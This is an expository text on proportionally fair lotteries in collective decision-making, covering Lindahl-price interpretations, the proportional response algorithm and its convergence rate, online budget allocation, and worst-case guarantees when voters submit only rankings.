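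With this limit, every mixture of table tennis and music that gives table tennis between 1/6 and 4/9 of the hours is an equilibrium. Voter 3's utility falls from 1/2 at the proportionally fair end to 1/3 at the other, which is no more than voter 3 could secure alone. The range arises from the problem described earlier with the zero of the utility scale. Gul and Pesendorfer show that each of their equilibria is the Nash rule's choice after some voters' zeros are raised, as long as no alternative in use gives any voter less than their new zero. The 4/9 end corresponds to raising the zeros of voters 1 and 2 by 1/3.

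Every equilibrium is in the core, and with two voters every core outcome is an equilibrium. The Nash rule's choice is the only equilibrium when every voter has approval utilities, with a value of 0 for disagreement. So the market argument for the Nash rule is complete for approval ballots, but for finer utilities it depends on whether voters may choose as if there were no limit on the total. The standard definition lets them do so, which seems natural for money, since a town could in principle buy more of something than its present budget allows, but is harder to defend for probabilities.

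### What the market story can justify

Fain and colleagues call the prices "purely hypothetical" and care only about the allocation. Nobody in the shared room pays anything. The usual case for a market outcome is that people chose it freely at prices they had no power to set, and neither is true here. Somebody calculates the prices from the voters' utilities after finding the lottery, and the equivalence guarantees that suitable prices exist, so the fact that everyone would choose this lottery at these prices can't be independent evidence that it is fair. The voters' choice is also weak, because at the prices in the table each of them is indifferent between many purchases. For example, Voter 3 would be just as happy with half the hours of reading and nothing else.

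Any fairness in the market must come from the equal budgets. Gul and Pesendorfer interpret a voter's share of the money as the probability with which that voter should win a single prize that everyone wants. Equal budgets then mean equal chances, which most people would accept in that case. The market extends this judgement to cases in which the voters' interests overlap, although the example of the cakes shows that it can be extended in more than one way.

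The personal prices are harder to interpret. When people buy private goods at common prices with equal budgets, nobody prefers anyone else's purchases, because they could have bought those instead. This is a strong argument for competitive equilibrium from equal incomes, but it has no good counterpart for shared goods. Voter 3 pays 0.4 for the same music that costs voter 1 only 0.3. Asking whether voter 3 would rather have voter 1's prices doesn't settle whether this is unfair, because reading is free at those prices and voter 3 would demand an unlimited amount of it. Gul and Pesendorfer note that efficiency may require two people to contribute different amounts to the same public good, which makes the test difficult to apply.

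A voter's price also depends on the utilities the voter reports. If voter 1 reported a utility of 0.5 for music instead of the true 0.6, table tennis would get 26% of the hours instead of 17%, and voter 1's true utility would rise from 0.67 to 0.71. By pretending to like music less, voter 1 lowers their price for it from 0.30 to 0.26, and the other two voters have to cover more of its cost. This is the free-riding problem that Samuelson's successors worked on. It doesn't arise when a shopper buys bread, because the shopper can't lower the price by pretending to like bread less.

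The market interpretation is most accurate when the money is real, as when donors pool their gifts to charity. Each donor's budget is then the amount they gave, and the contributions show where it went.

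## How is a proportionally fair lottery computed, and how close is close enough?

We solved the shared room by hand because three alternatives leave only a few cases to check. A city with fifty projects and thousands of voters needs a computer, and the Nash rule gives it a well-behaved problem: choose non-negative shares x that sum to 1 and maximise

Σ_i log u_i(x).

Taking logarithms also helps with computation. If 1,100 voters each have a utility of 1/2, the product of their utilities is too small for a standard computer number to represent, but the sum of their logarithms is about −762. The problem is also a convex program, so a method that keeps increasing the sum cannot get stuck at a lottery that is better than its neighbours but isn't the best overall.

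Any general-purpose solver for convex programs can therefore find a proportionally fair lottery, but there is also a method simple enough for a spreadsheet.

### Multiplying shares by scores

The method starts with any lottery that gives every alternative a positive share. It multiplies each alternative's share by its score (the average ratio for a move to that alternative), then repeats with the new shares. The shares still sum to 1 because the scores, weighted by the current shares, average 1.

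In the shared room, the uniform lottery gives table tennis a score of 1.25, reading 0.625 and music 1.125. Multiplying each activity's share of 1/3 by its score gives new shares of 0.417, 0.208 and 0.375. The table shows the results of repeating this update.

| Steps | Table tennis | Reading | Music | Nash welfare | PF value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.533 | 1.250 |
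| 1 | 0.417 | 0.208 | 0.375 | 0.563 | 1.085 |
| 2 | 0.433 | 0.160 | 0.407 | 0.570 | 1.085 |
| 10 | 0.301 | 0.032 | 0.667 | 0.597 | 1.033 |
| 20 | 0.206 | 0.001 | 0.792 | 0.605 | 1.006 |
| Limit | 0.167 | 0 | 0.833 | 0.606 | 1 |

Table tennis's share grows for two steps and then falls by more than half. At first voters 1 and 2 get too little utility, and table tennis is the quickest way to raise it. As music's share grows, it raises their utility too, and the score of table tennis drops below 1.

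In each step of the method, which Kroer and Peters call *proportional response*, every voter controls 1/n of the hours and divides them in proportion to the utility that each activity gave them under the last timetable. Under the uniform lottery, voter 1 gets utility 1/3 from table tennis and 1/5 from music, so they put five-eighths of their hours into table tennis and three-eighths into music. Adding up the three voters' choices gives the new timetable. In a Lindahl equilibrium, the voters' contributions already have these proportions, so nobody changes them.

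### Why it ends at the right lottery

A step leaves a lottery unchanged exactly when every alternative with a positive share has a score of 1. Every proportionally fair lottery meets this condition, but so do some others. In the room example, table tennis and reading each score 1 under random dictatorship, and music scores 1 when it has the whole share. Neither lottery is proportionally fair, because in each one an alternative with no share scores more than 1. A step can't correct this, because multiplying a share of zero by any score gives zero.

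This is why every alternative needs a positive share at the start. Music has a score of about 1.2 near random dictatorship, so even a tiny share of music grows by about 20% at each step and the timetable moves away from that lottery.

Zhao (2021), in *Convergence Rate Analysis of the Multiplicative Gradient Method for PET-Type Problems*, gives a short proof that the method reaches the maximum and a bound on how long it takes. Let x* be a lottery with the largest Nash welfare, and let the gap at x be the average of log u_i(x*) minus the average of log u_i(x). The proof measures the distance from x* to x by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

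D = Σ_a x*(a)·log(x*(a)/x(a)),

which is zero when the two lotteries are the same and positive otherwise. A step multiplies x(a) by its score s(a), so it reduces D by exactly Σ_a x*(a)·log s(a).

This reduction is at least as large as the gap. To see why, write the score of a at x as

s(a) = Σ_i p_i(a)·(u_i(x*)/u_i(x)), where p_i(a) = u_i(a)/(n·u_i(x*)).

The weights p_i(a) are the Lindahl prices, and they add up to 1 for every alternative that x* uses. The logarithm of a weighted average is at least the weighted average of the logarithms, so log s(a) is at least Σ_i p_i(a)·log(u_i(x*)/u_i(x)). When we average this bound over alternatives, weighted by x*, each voter's prices average to their budget of 1/n, so the right-hand side becomes the gap.

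From the uniform lottery, D is at most log m at the start, and it can't fall below zero. The gaps at all the steps together therefore add up to no more than log m. Thomas Cover, an information theorist, had already proved that Nash welfare never falls from one step to the next, so the latest gap is always the smallest. After t steps, then, the gap is at most

log(m)/(t + 1).

This bound doesn't depend on the number of voters. With 100 projects, 460 steps are enough to reduce the gap to 0.01, which puts Nash welfare within 1% of the maximum. For 10,000 voters, that takes just under a billion multiplications, which a laptop can do easily.

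The bound is also loose in easy cases. After ten steps in the shared room example, the bound on the gap is 0.100, but the true gap is 0.015. Close to the limit, each step in this example cuts the share of reading by about a third and the remaining error in the share of table tennis by about a tenth.

### Portfolios and scanners

Cover published the method in 1984 to solve the investor's problem described earlier. *Variance Reduction Methods for Dirichlet Expectations* (2026) shows that estimating the mixture of topics that best explains a document's words is a special case of the same problem.

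According to Zhao, information theorists used the method in the 1970s, and it is also used in medical imaging. In positron emission tomography, a patient receives a radioactive substance and a ring of detectors counts the particles that the body emits. Each small cell of tissue is an alternative, and each detector is a voter whose weight is the fraction of the particles it counted. A detector's utility for a cell is the probability that the detector catches a particle emitted from that cell. The lottery with the largest Nash welfare is the maximum-likelihood estimate of where the substance went.

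Despite all this use, nobody had a general proof of how fast the method converges until recently. *The Generalized Multiplicative Gradient Method for A Class of Convex Optimization Problems* (2022) credits Cover with proving that the objective approaches its maximum, and Csiszár and Tusnády with proving that the shares converge, but neither result gave a rate. Sources differ on whether Iusem also proved the rate. Zhao describes the 2021 proof as the first, but notes that Iusem had derived a similar inequality for problems in which every alternative has the same total utility. Chu and Li (2026), in *Multiplicative Gradient Method for Log-Homogeneous Optimization*, list Iusem among those who proved the rate. Kroer and Peters reached the same rate independently of Zhao, by a different argument.

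### Why such a crude method is fast

Zhao found the method's performance somewhat mysterious. It has no step size to tune, yet in experiments it beat two more elaborate methods designed for the same problem. Standard gradient methods aren't much help as a comparison, because their guarantees hold only if the slope of the objective changes at a limited rate, and the slope of log u grows without bound as u approaches zero.

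Kroer and Peters explain the speed by rewriting the problem. Each voter i chooses contributions b_i(a), which add up to 1/n, and the share x(a) is the sum of the contributions to a. The new program maximises

Σ_i Σ_a b_i(a)·log(u_i(a)·x(a)/b_i(a)).

The ratio x(a)/b_i(a) is large when others contribute most of x(a), so the objective favours contributions to alternatives that the voter values and others also support. For fixed x, the best contributions for voter i are proportional to u_i(a)·x(a), and the voter's part of the sum is then (1/n)·log(n·u_i(x)). The value of the new program is therefore at most the average log utility plus a constant. It reaches this bound at a Lindahl equilibrium, where the best contributions add up to x, so the two programs select the same lotteries.

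Proportional response is *mirror descent* applied to this new program. Mirror descent is a standard method that replaces the objective with a linear approximation at each step, then moves to the point with the highest approximate value minus a penalty for distance from the current point. Kroer and Peters use the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the penalty and show that it is always at least as large as the error in the approximation. The method can therefore safely take full steps, and its convergence rate follows from known results about mirror descent.

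Their explanation needs a larger program, with a variable for every pair of a voter and an alternative instead of one for each alternative. Chu and Li avoid the extra variables by showing that multiplying shares by a power of the slope is mirror descent on a different substitute function. Their proof also covers other problems, including market equilibria and the design of experiments. For portfolios, it gives the rate already known.

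### Answers that no fraction can express

A method that works in fractions can't always compute a proportionally fair lottery exactly. In the earlier example with four voters and three projects, the fair shares involve √17, which is irrational. Starting from equal shares, proportional response gives project 1 a share of 1/3, then 1/2, 7/12 and 47/76, approaching about 0.6404 without reaching the exact value.

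Markets for private goods don't have this problem. Kroer and Peters point out that when the utilities and budgets are fractions, such a market always has an equilibrium in fractions, because its conditions are linear in the reciprocals of the prices. In a Lindahl equilibrium, people's prices for each project must add up to 1, and a sum of prices is not linear in their reciprocals. So a computer can only approximate the lottery, and someone has to decide when to stop.

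### A certificate that works in one direction

The proof of the rate also gives a stopping rule. The gap is at most a weighted average of the logarithms of the scores, so it cannot exceed the logarithm of the largest score. The largest score is the PF value, so this is the earlier bound on Nash welfare in logarithmic form. After ten steps in the shared room, the PF value is 1.033, which proves that no timetable has a Nash welfare more than 3.3% higher. The maximum is actually 1.5% higher.

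The check takes no extra computation, because the method already calculates the scores. A program can sensibly stop when the largest multiplier falls below, say, 1.01. The multiplier doesn't always fall from one step to the next, though. In the shared room, the PF value rises from 1.0849 to 1.0854 between the first and second steps, even though Nash welfare increases.

Kroer and Peters point out that a small PF value, which places a lottery close to the core, also makes it an approximate Lindahl equilibrium. At the usual prices, every voter spends exactly their budget and can't afford anything better. The equilibrium is only approximate because the voters' prices for some alternative may add up to slightly more than 1.

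Nearly maximal Nash welfare is a much weaker guarantee of fairness. Suppose 99 voters want only alternative a and one wants only b. The fair lottery gives b a share of 1%. The lottery (0.9999, 0.0001) gives b only 0.01%, yet its Nash welfare is 0.912, less than 4% below the maximum of 0.946. Its PF value is 100, because switching to b would multiply the lone voter's utility by 10,000, which averages to 100 over all 100 voters.

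Nash welfare is a geometric mean, so when one of 100 voters loses 99% of their utility, Nash welfare falls only to 0.01^(1/100), or about 0.955, of its previous value. This effect shrinks as the electorate grows. With 1,000 voters, one of whom wants b, a lottery with a PF value of 100 can have Nash welfare as little as 0.4% below the maximum. A program that stops when Nash welfare is within 1% of the maximum might therefore return a lottery that gives some voter almost nothing. Proportional response would correct this in one step by multiplying the share of b by 100.

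Kroer and Peters prove a bound in this weaker direction. For n voters with equal budgets, a lottery that uses the whole budget and has a gap of ε < 1/(8n) has a PF value of at most

1 + 8n√ε.

In the 100-voter example, the lottery (0.9999, 0.0001) has a gap of 0.036. The bound requires a gap below 0.00125, so it does not apply. It applies if b gets 0.9% instead of the optimal 1%, because the gap is then 0.000054. For this lottery, the bound guarantees a PF value of at most 6.9, and the actual value is 1.11.

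For 100 voters, this bound alone guarantees a PF value of 1.1 only if the gap is below 0.000000016, and reaching that gap at the guaranteed rate would take about 44 million steps even with only two alternatives. Some solvers, however, need a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy. Combined with one of these, the bound proves that a computer can find a lottery with a PF value near 1 in a reasonable time. In practice, it is far better to calculate the PF value directly.

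How small the PF value should be depends on what the shares are for. If the shared room is open for 40 hours a week, the exact answer gives table tennis 6 hours and 40 minutes. Rounding this to 7 hours produces a PF value of 1.001, so no other timetable would raise the voters' utilities by more than 0.1% on average. The voters' stated utilities are surely less accurate than that, so further precision would be pointless.

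### Choosing one option at a time

A group that cannot mix alternatives in one decision may still be able to take turns over several decisions. *Fair and Efficient Social Choice in Dynamic Settings* (Freeman, Zahedi and Conitzer, 2017) studies groups that choose one alternative in each round without knowing what will be on offer in later rounds. The aim is to achieve a large product of the voters' total utilities over all rounds.

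Maximising the product separately in each round can leave everyone worse off. If two people can choose between (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), the last option has the largest product every time and gives them 1 each per round. Alternating between the first two would give them an average of 1.5 each.

Freeman and colleagues compare two rules that keep a running total for each voter. The *greedy* rule picks the alternative with the largest product of new totals. The *proportional fair* rule, which engineers already used in wireless networks, picks the alternative with the largest sum of percentage gains over the existing totals. Suppose two voters have totals of 1 and 3. The first option would add 2 and 3 to these totals, and the second would add 3 and 1. The greedy rule picks the first option, because its product is 3 × 6 = 18 and the second option's is 4 × 4 = 16. The proportional fair rule picks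 the second option, because its percentage gains are 300% + 33% = 333% and the first option's are 200% + 100% = 300%.

When the alternatives and utilities stay the same, the proportional fair rule always picks the alternative with the highest score against the average of the past rounds, which is the strongest objection to that average. Applied to the shared room, with the same tiny starting total for each voter, the rule gives three sessions of table tennis, one of reading and six of music in the first ten. This mixture already has a PF value of 1.04.

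The starting totals are needed because a percentage gain over zero is undefined. Freeman and colleagues start voters who have nothing with an infinitesimal amount, which gives them priority over everyone else, but the size of that amount can affect the choice. The rule can also pass over a good compromise. In the first round of the example with (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), it never picks (1, 1), while the greedy rule always does.

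The proportional fair rule has the better theoretical defence. Freeman and colleagues show that any rule with four properties must make choices that this rule could make:

- Rescaling a voter's utilities changes nothing.
- When all totals are equal, a voter with utilities of 3 and 2 for two alternatives counts the same as three voters who want only the first and two who want only the second.
- When every voter wants just one alternative and all totals are equal, the most popular alternative wins.
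- Voters who have nothing so far come first.

There is less evidence on how well the rules perform. Freeman and colleagues tested both on data from twelve computer programs that competed for two units of extra power in each of 497 rounds. Each rule reached about 80% of the Nash welfare that a planner who knew the future could have achieved, and the greedy rule did slightly better over short periods. These results come from a single data set and may not hold for others.

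### Spending a budget before all the projects are known

Banerjee, Gkatzelis and colleagues (2022) offer guarantees in *Proportionally Fair Online Allocation of Public Goods with Predictions*. In their model, projects arrive one at a time over T rounds. A decision-maker with budget B must choose how much to spend on each, up to 1 unit, before seeing the next, and can't take money back. They measure the result by its PF value against the best spending plan in hindsight.

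With approval utilities and a budget of 1, their algorithm guarantees a PF value of 2·log(2n), where n is the number of voters. It sets aside half of the budget to protect individual voters, spending 1/(2n) on each project that is the first one some voter approves. From the other half, it adds just enough to each project to keep its score below 2·log(2n), counting only the utility already promised to the voters.

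Suppose ten voters see a park that seven of them approve, and then a library that the other three approve. The target PF value is 2·log 20, or about 6. The algorithm gives the park 11.7% of the budget and the library 5%, and keeps the remaining 83% in case a more popular project arrives. If no more projects arrive, the PF value is 6, whereas dividing the budget with the full list of projects in advance could have achieved 1.

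Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Banerjee and colleagues construct sequences in which projects with two supporters each come first, then projects with three, then four, until at some point the increase stops. The algorithm has to decide how much to spend on each project without knowing whether projects with wider support will follow, so it can run out of money before they arrive or hold money back for projects that never come. Banerjee and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a PF value below about half of log n, even if it knows how many projects each voter will approve.

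The problem is much harder with general utilities. A single voter's utilities for successive projects might be 1, then a million, then a million million, and then drop to zero at some unknown point. Any project could be the last valuable one, so the fund can do little better than spread its money evenly. No algorithm can guarantee a PF value below T/(2B), which is 500 for T = 1,000 projects and a budget of B = 1.

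The fund can do better with an accurate forecast of each voter's total utility for all the projects together, even if it doesn't know which projects that utility will come from. A version of the same algorithm then guarantees 4·log(2T/B), or about 30 in this case. It spends half of the budget evenly and uses the forecasts to calculate how much utility this half will eventually give each voter. Banerjee and colleagues prove that no algorithm with these forecasts can improve on the logarithm by more than a constant factor.

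A fund that is unsure of its forecasts should guess low, because overestimates weaken the guarantee more than underestimates do. If the fund underestimates every voter's total by a factor of 10, the guaranteed upper bound on the PF value rises by 4·log 10, from about 30 to 40. If it overestimates even one voter's total by a factor of 10, the bound becomes ten times weaker, because the algorithm's calculations include utility that this voter will never receive.

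## What can be guaranteed when voters only rank the alternatives?

Finding a proportionally fair lottery requires every voter's utilities, which most ballots don't contain. A voter can rank the park ahead of the library without knowing whether the library is worth 60% or 80% as much to them. Ebadian and colleagues ask what a rule can guarantee using only rankings, which are easier for voters to provide and reveal less about their preferences.

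In this model, voters still have utilities, but the rule uses only their rankings. Utilities are *consistent* with a ranking if no alternative has a higher utility than one the voter ranks above it. A voter who likes two alternatives equally may rank either one higher. The *worst-case PF value* of a lottery is the largest PF value it has under any utilities consistent with the rankings.

This is a form of distortion, the factor that a rule can lose because it uses only rankings. Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced the idea in 2006 for total utility, comparing the best possible total with the total a rule achieves. For proportional fairness, the best possible PF value is always 1, so the distortion is the worst-case PF value. Results about total utility need an assumption about units, for example that each voter's utilities sum to 1. The PF value doesn't depend on units, so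 the results here hold for all non-negative utilities.

### The worst utilities are approvals

Infinitely many utilities fit any set of ballots, but one formula covers them all. Let h_i(a) be the set containing a and everything that voter i ranks above a, and let x(h_i(a)) be the total share that x gives to this set. The worst-case PF value of x is the largest, over all alternatives a, of

(1/n) Σ_i 1/x(h_i(a)).

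To prove this, fix an alternative a and find the utilities that maximise its score. The score is the average of the ratios u_i(a)/u_i(x), and each ratio depends on one voter's utilities, so we can treat the voters separately. Voter i's utility for everything in h_i(a) is at least u_i(a), so u_i(x) is at least x(h_i(a))·u_i(a), and the ratio is at most 1/x(h_i(a)). The ratio equals this bound if the voter has a utility of 1 for everything in h_i(a) and 0 for the rest. The worst case is therefore approval utilities in which each voter approves a and everything they rank above it.

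The formula contains no utilities, so it also makes sense to people who doubt that utilities can be measured. It is the reciprocal of a harmonic mean. If the worst-case PF value is 2, then for every alternative a, the share of the budget that goes to a or to alternatives a voter ranks above a has a harmonic mean across voters of at least one half.

### Two alternatives

Suppose a fraction α of the voters prefer the park to the library, and the park gets a share β of the budget. The park's score is highest if its supporters want nothing else and the library's supporters like both equally. It is then α/β + (1 − α). The highest possible score for the library is α + (1 − α)/(1 − β). Raising β lowers the first number and raises the second, so the best β makes them equal:

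β/(1 − β) = √(α/(1 − α)).

The worst-case PF value is then 1 + √(α(1 − α)).

| Voters who prefer the park | Best share for the park | Worst-case PF value | Worst-case PF value of random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 70% | 60% | 1.46 | 1.70 |
| 90% | 75% | 1.30 | 1.90 |
| 99% | 91% | 1.10 | 1.99 |

When seven voters cared only about the park and three only about the library, the fair split was 70% to 30%. With rankings alone, the fair split is 60% to 40%, because the ballots don't show whether the park's supporters would be just as happy with the library.

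Random dictatorship divides the budget in proportion to first-place votes, so in the third row it gives the library 10%. If the park's supporters are indifferent between the two, moving the whole budget to the library would multiply the other voters' utility by ten without making anyone worse off. The average ratio for that move is 0.9 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9.

No rule can guarantee a PF value below 1.5 when voters are evenly divided, which is the hardest case. The corresponding number for Nash welfare is √2, or about 1.41, so some other lottery could have a Nash welfare 41% higher. The shares that give the best Nash welfare guarantee lie between those of the two rules in the table, for instance 82% for the park when 90% of the voters prefer it.

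In the last row, one voter in a hundred gets 9% of the budget for the library, because the split guards against the worst case, in which the other 99 might not mind. If the group has reason to think they do mind, it should give the library less.

### Three voters and three alternatives

Ebadian and colleagues work through an example in which voter 1 ranks a₁ above a₂ above a₃, voter 2 ranks a₂ above a₁ above a₃, and voter 3 ranks a₁ above a₃ above a₂. If the shares are x₁, x₂ and x₃, the highest possible scores are

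- a₁: (2/x₁ + 1/(x₁ + x₂))/3
- a₂: (1/(x₁ + x₂) + 1/x₂ + 1)/3
- a₃: (2 + 1/(x₁ + x₃))/3.

The 1 in the second line is for voter 3, who ranks a₂ last. They value every other alternative at least as much, so moving to a₂ can't increase their utility.

| Lottery (shares of a₁, a₂, a₃) | Highest score of a₁ | Highest score of a₂ | Highest score of a₃ | Worst-case PF value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on a₁ | 1 | ∞ | 1 | ∞ |
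| Uniform | 2.50 | 1.83 | 1.17 | 2.50 |
| (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) | 1.78 | 2.11 | 1.11 | 2.11 |
| Random dictatorship (2/3, 1/3, 0) | 1.33 | 1.67 | 1.17 | 1.67 |
| Best (0.586, 0.414, 0) | 1.47 | 1.47 | 1.24 | 1.47 |

All three voters rank a₁ above a₃, so any set h_i(a) that contains a₃ also contains a₁. Moving a₃'s share to a₁ therefore can't reduce any of the sums x(h_i(a)). So the best lottery gives a₃ nothing, and x₁ + x₂ = 1. The first two scores become (2/x₁ + 1)/3 and (2 + 1/x₂)/3, and setting them equal gives x₁² − 4x₁ + 2 = 0. The solution between 0 and 1 is x₁ = 2 − √2, so x₂ = √2 − 1 and the worst-case PF value is 1 + √2/3, or about 1.47.

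No lottery in this example is in the core under all consistent utilities. If each voter approves only their favourite, voters 1 and 3 can secure 2/3 for a₁ and voter 2 can secure 1/3 for a₂, so (2/3, 1/3, 0) is the only lottery in the core. If voter 2 instead likes all three alternatives equally, putting all the probability on a₁ raises the utilities of voters 1 and 3 from 2/3 to 1 and leaves voter 2's unchanged, so all three voters together block that lottery. The ballots are the same in both cases, so a rule based only on rankings must choose the same lottery in both, and that lottery is outside the core in at least one of them.

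The problem remains even if every member of a blocking group has to gain. Take two voters who rank a, c, b and b, c, a. If they approve only their favourites, the core requires an even split between a and b. If both also approve c, they can each double their utility by moving from that split to c.

In the shared room, voters 1 and 2 would rank table tennis first, music second and reading last, and voter 3 would rank them in the opposite order. The lottery with the smallest worst-case PF value gives half of the hours to table tennis, a third to reading and a sixth to music, which makes each activity's highest possible score 5/3. Under the voters' actual utilities, this lottery's PF value is only 1.13, but all three voters are worse off than under the proportionally fair lottery, with utilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.43 instead of 0.67, 0.67 and 0.5. The proportionally fair lottery, however, has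 an infinite worst-case PF value, because it gives reading no hours and voter 3's ranking is consistent with valuing only reading.

### Random dictatorship and common second choices

The formula also bounds the worst-case PF value of random dictatorship. If a fraction p of the voters have the same favourite, its share is p. For any alternative a, the set h_i(a) contains voter i's favourite, so the ratio for each of these voters is at most 1/p, and together they add at most p × 1/p = 1 to the average. Summing over all favourites shows that the worst-case PF value is at most the number of different favourites.

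Random dictatorship can do as badly as this bound allows. Suppose there are 100 projects and the voters form 99 equal groups, each with its own favourite, and everyone ranks the same project c second. Random dictatorship gives c nothing. If each voter has utility 1 for both their favourite and c, and 0 for every other project, they get a utility of 1/99, but would get 1 if c received the whole budget, so the PF value is 99. Giving half of the budget to c and dividing the rest equally between the favourites keeps the worst-case PF value below 4.

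In this example it is obvious which project to fund. In general, many compromises might exist at different levels of the rankings, and it is less clear that one lottery can provide for all of them.

### A logarithmic guarantee

Ebadian and colleagues prove that for any set of ballots over m alternatives, some lottery has a worst-case PF value of at most

2(1 + ln 2m),

where ln is the natural logarithm. This is about 8 for ten alternatives, 12.6 for a hundred and 17.2 for a thousand.

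The proof treats the choice as a game. The group chooses a lottery x, an adversary who has seen x chooses an alternative a, and the group loses the amount

R(x, a) = (1/n) Σ_i 1/x(h_i(a)).

The adversary picks the worst a, so the group's smallest possible loss is the worst-case PF value of the best lottery. This value stays the same if the adversary can choose a lottery z over alternatives and the loss is the average of R(x, a) under z, because an average can't exceed its largest term.

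The loss is linear in z and convex in x, where convexity means that the loss from a mixture of two lotteries is never more than the same mixture of their losses. The loss can be infinite when shares are zero, but we can avoid this by restricting the group to lotteries that give every alternative at least 1/(2m). John von Neumann's minimax theorem then implies that the group can guarantee the same loss moving first as it could if the adversary had to announce z first. So it is enough to find a good reply to each z.

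The reply in the proof puts half of the probability on the adversary's own lottery and spreads the other half evenly:

x(a) = z(a)/2 + 1/(2m).

If the adversary often picks an alternative, the reply gives that alternative a large share. To see that this is enough, consider a single voter and number the alternatives in that voter's order, a₁ to a_m. Let T_j be the total share of the top j alternatives, with T₀ = 0. The voter's average ratio is the sum of z(a_j)/T_j over all j. Since z(a_j) is less than twice x(a_j), and x(a_j) = T_j − T_{j−1}, this is less than

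2 Σ_j (T_j − T_{j−1})/T_j.

The first term of the sum is 1. Each later term is at most ln T_j − ln T_{j−1}, because 1 − r ≤ −ln r. These differences sum to ln T_m − ln T₁, which is at most ln 2m because T_m = 1 and T₁ ≥ 1/(2m). Every voter's average ratio is therefore below 2(1 + ln 2m), and so is the average over voters.

Dividing the weight evenly between z and the uniform lottery is convenient but gives a looser bound than necessary. If the uniform lottery has weight ε instead of 1/2, the same steps give a bound of (1 + ln(m/ε))/(1 − ε). For a hundred alternatives, taking ε = 1/10 improves the guarantee from 12.6 to 8.8.

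This implies two further guarantees, by the earlier relations between the PF value and other measures. Whatever the true utilities are, the lottery is in the 2(1 + ln 2m)-approximate core, and no other lottery has more than 2(1 + ln 2m) times its Nash welfare. No strategyproof rule comes close to this guarantee.

### Why no rule can do much better

Ebadian and colleagues use an example with compromises at every level to show that the logarithm is unavoidable. There are eight voters and fifteen alternatives, and each voter has a different first choice. Four other alternatives are each the second choice of two voters, two more are each the third choice of four voters, and the last is everyone's fourth choice.

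The rankings don't show how many alternatives each voter approves. If everyone approves only their top choice, the best split gives each of the eight first choices an equal share of the budget. If everyone approves their top four, the whole budget should go to the fourth choice, which they all share. A cautious lottery could divide 40% of the budget between the first choices and 20% between the alternatives at each of the next three ranks.

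| Each voter approves | Best lottery | Utility from the best lottery | Utility from the cautious lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top choice | Split between 8 first choices | 1/8 | 1/20 |
| Top 2 | Split between 4 second choices | 1/4 | 1/10 |
| Top 3 | Split between 2 third choices | 1/2 | 1/5 |
| Top 4 | All on the fourth choice | 1 | 2/5 |

The best lottery is 2.5 times better in every row, and no cautious lottery can make all four ratios smaller than that.

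The general example has k ranks of this kind, 2^(k−1) voters and m = 2^k − 1 alternatives. Suppose a rule chooses a lottery x. For each rank j, let s_j be the voters' average utility from x when they approve their top j alternatives, divided by the highest average utility any lottery could then give them. A share of the budget spent on rank j adds its full amount to s_j, half as much to s_{j+1}, a quarter as much to s_{j+2}, and so on, because each alternative one rank down has twice as many supporters. The numbers s₁ to s_k therefore add up to less than 2, so the smallest is below 2/k.

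For that rank, the best lottery gives everyone more than k/2 times the average utility from x. The Nash welfare of x can't exceed this average, so the best lottery's Nash welfare is more than k/2 times that of x. The PF value of x is at least as large as this ratio, so it also exceeds k/2. Since k is just above log₂ m, no rule can guarantee a factor below (1/2)·log₂ m for either measure.

The same example limits how closely a rule can approximate the core. If the best lottery gives everyone a utility of γ, the average utility from x is below 2γ/k. At least half of the voters must then get less than 4γ/k, since otherwise the average would exceed 2γ/k. These voters could take half of the budget and spend it as the best lottery does. Each would get γ/2, more than k/8 times their present utility. No rule can therefore guarantee a core factor below (1/8)·log₂ m. This limit is weak for realistic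 numbers of alternatives, since it is only about 1.25 for a thousand.

A 2022 conference poster by Ebadian and colleagues listed as an open problem whether any rule could keep the loss in Nash welfare below a constant. The best lower bound at the time was e, about 2.72. The 2024 journal version settled the question with the layered example, which an anonymous reviewer had suggested.

We can tighten both bounds. If the number of alternatives grows by a factor b from one rank to the next, instead of doubling, the same argument gives a lower bound of roughly (1 − 1/b)/ln b times ln m. The coefficient of ln m is 0.72 for b = 2 and 0.82 for b = 1.5, and it approaches 1 as b approaches 1. The upper bound approaches ln m if the uniform part of the group's reply shrinks slowly as m grows. So the best possible guarantee is close to ln m when there are very many alternatives.

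This guarantee is modest. Suppose there are 100 projects and 40% of the voters approve the same one. With a worst-case PF value of 8.8, those voters are guaranteed only that, on average, 0.4/8.8, or about 4.5%, of the budget goes to projects they approve. If utilities were known, they would be guaranteed 40%. But the bound covers the worst possible ballots. The guarantee for a particular set of ballots can be computed, and it may be much better.

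### Computing the lottery

The existence proof doesn't construct a lottery, because the group's reply depends on a z that we don't know. But we can search for a lottery directly using the formula for the worst-case PF value. The formula is convex in the shares, so any local optimum is also a global one, as with the Nash rule.

Ebadian and colleagues use *subgradient descent*. Each step finds the alternative with the highest possible score and moves the budget towards alternatives that many voters rank at least as high as that one, with more weight on voters for whom x(h_i(a)) is small. In the three-voter example, random dictatorship has its highest possible score at a₂, and this score falls by about 0.03 for each percentage point moved from a₁ to a₂. The move doesn't change the other two voters' ratios, so the whole fall comes from voter 2, who has only a third of the budget on their favourite.

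The slopes grow without bound as shares approach zero, which could make the steps unstable. Ebadian and colleagues avoid this by showing that the best lottery can't give too little to anyone's favourite. If a fraction p of the voters rank an alternative first and its share is q, those voters alone contribute p/q to its score. The best lottery must therefore give the alternative at least p/(2(1 + ln 2m)). With these minimum shares imposed, the number of steps needed grows only polynomially with the numbers of voters and alternatives and with the required accuracy. In practice, they note, a standard convex solver is enough. *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (2026) studies the corresponding questions for total utility, including how to compute the best possible distortion for given ballots.

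### Turning ranks into scores

A simpler way to handle missing utilities is to give each rank a fixed score and treat the scores as if they were the voters' utilities. *Portioning using ordinal preferences* (Airiau, Aziz and colleagues, 2023) studies rules of this kind. With Borda scores, for example, a voter's last choice is worth 0, the next one up 1, and so on. The Nash rule then picks the lottery with the largest product of the voters' expected scores.

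The Nash rule's outcome depends on the scores assigned to the ranks. If a first choice is worth 1 and everything else 0, the rule is the same as random dictatorship. In the three-voter example of Ebadian and colleagues, if a first choice is worth 1, a second choice q and a last choice 0, the rule gives a₁ the whole budget whenever q is at least (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.38. Borda scores correspond to q = 1/2, so voter 2's favourite gets nothing.

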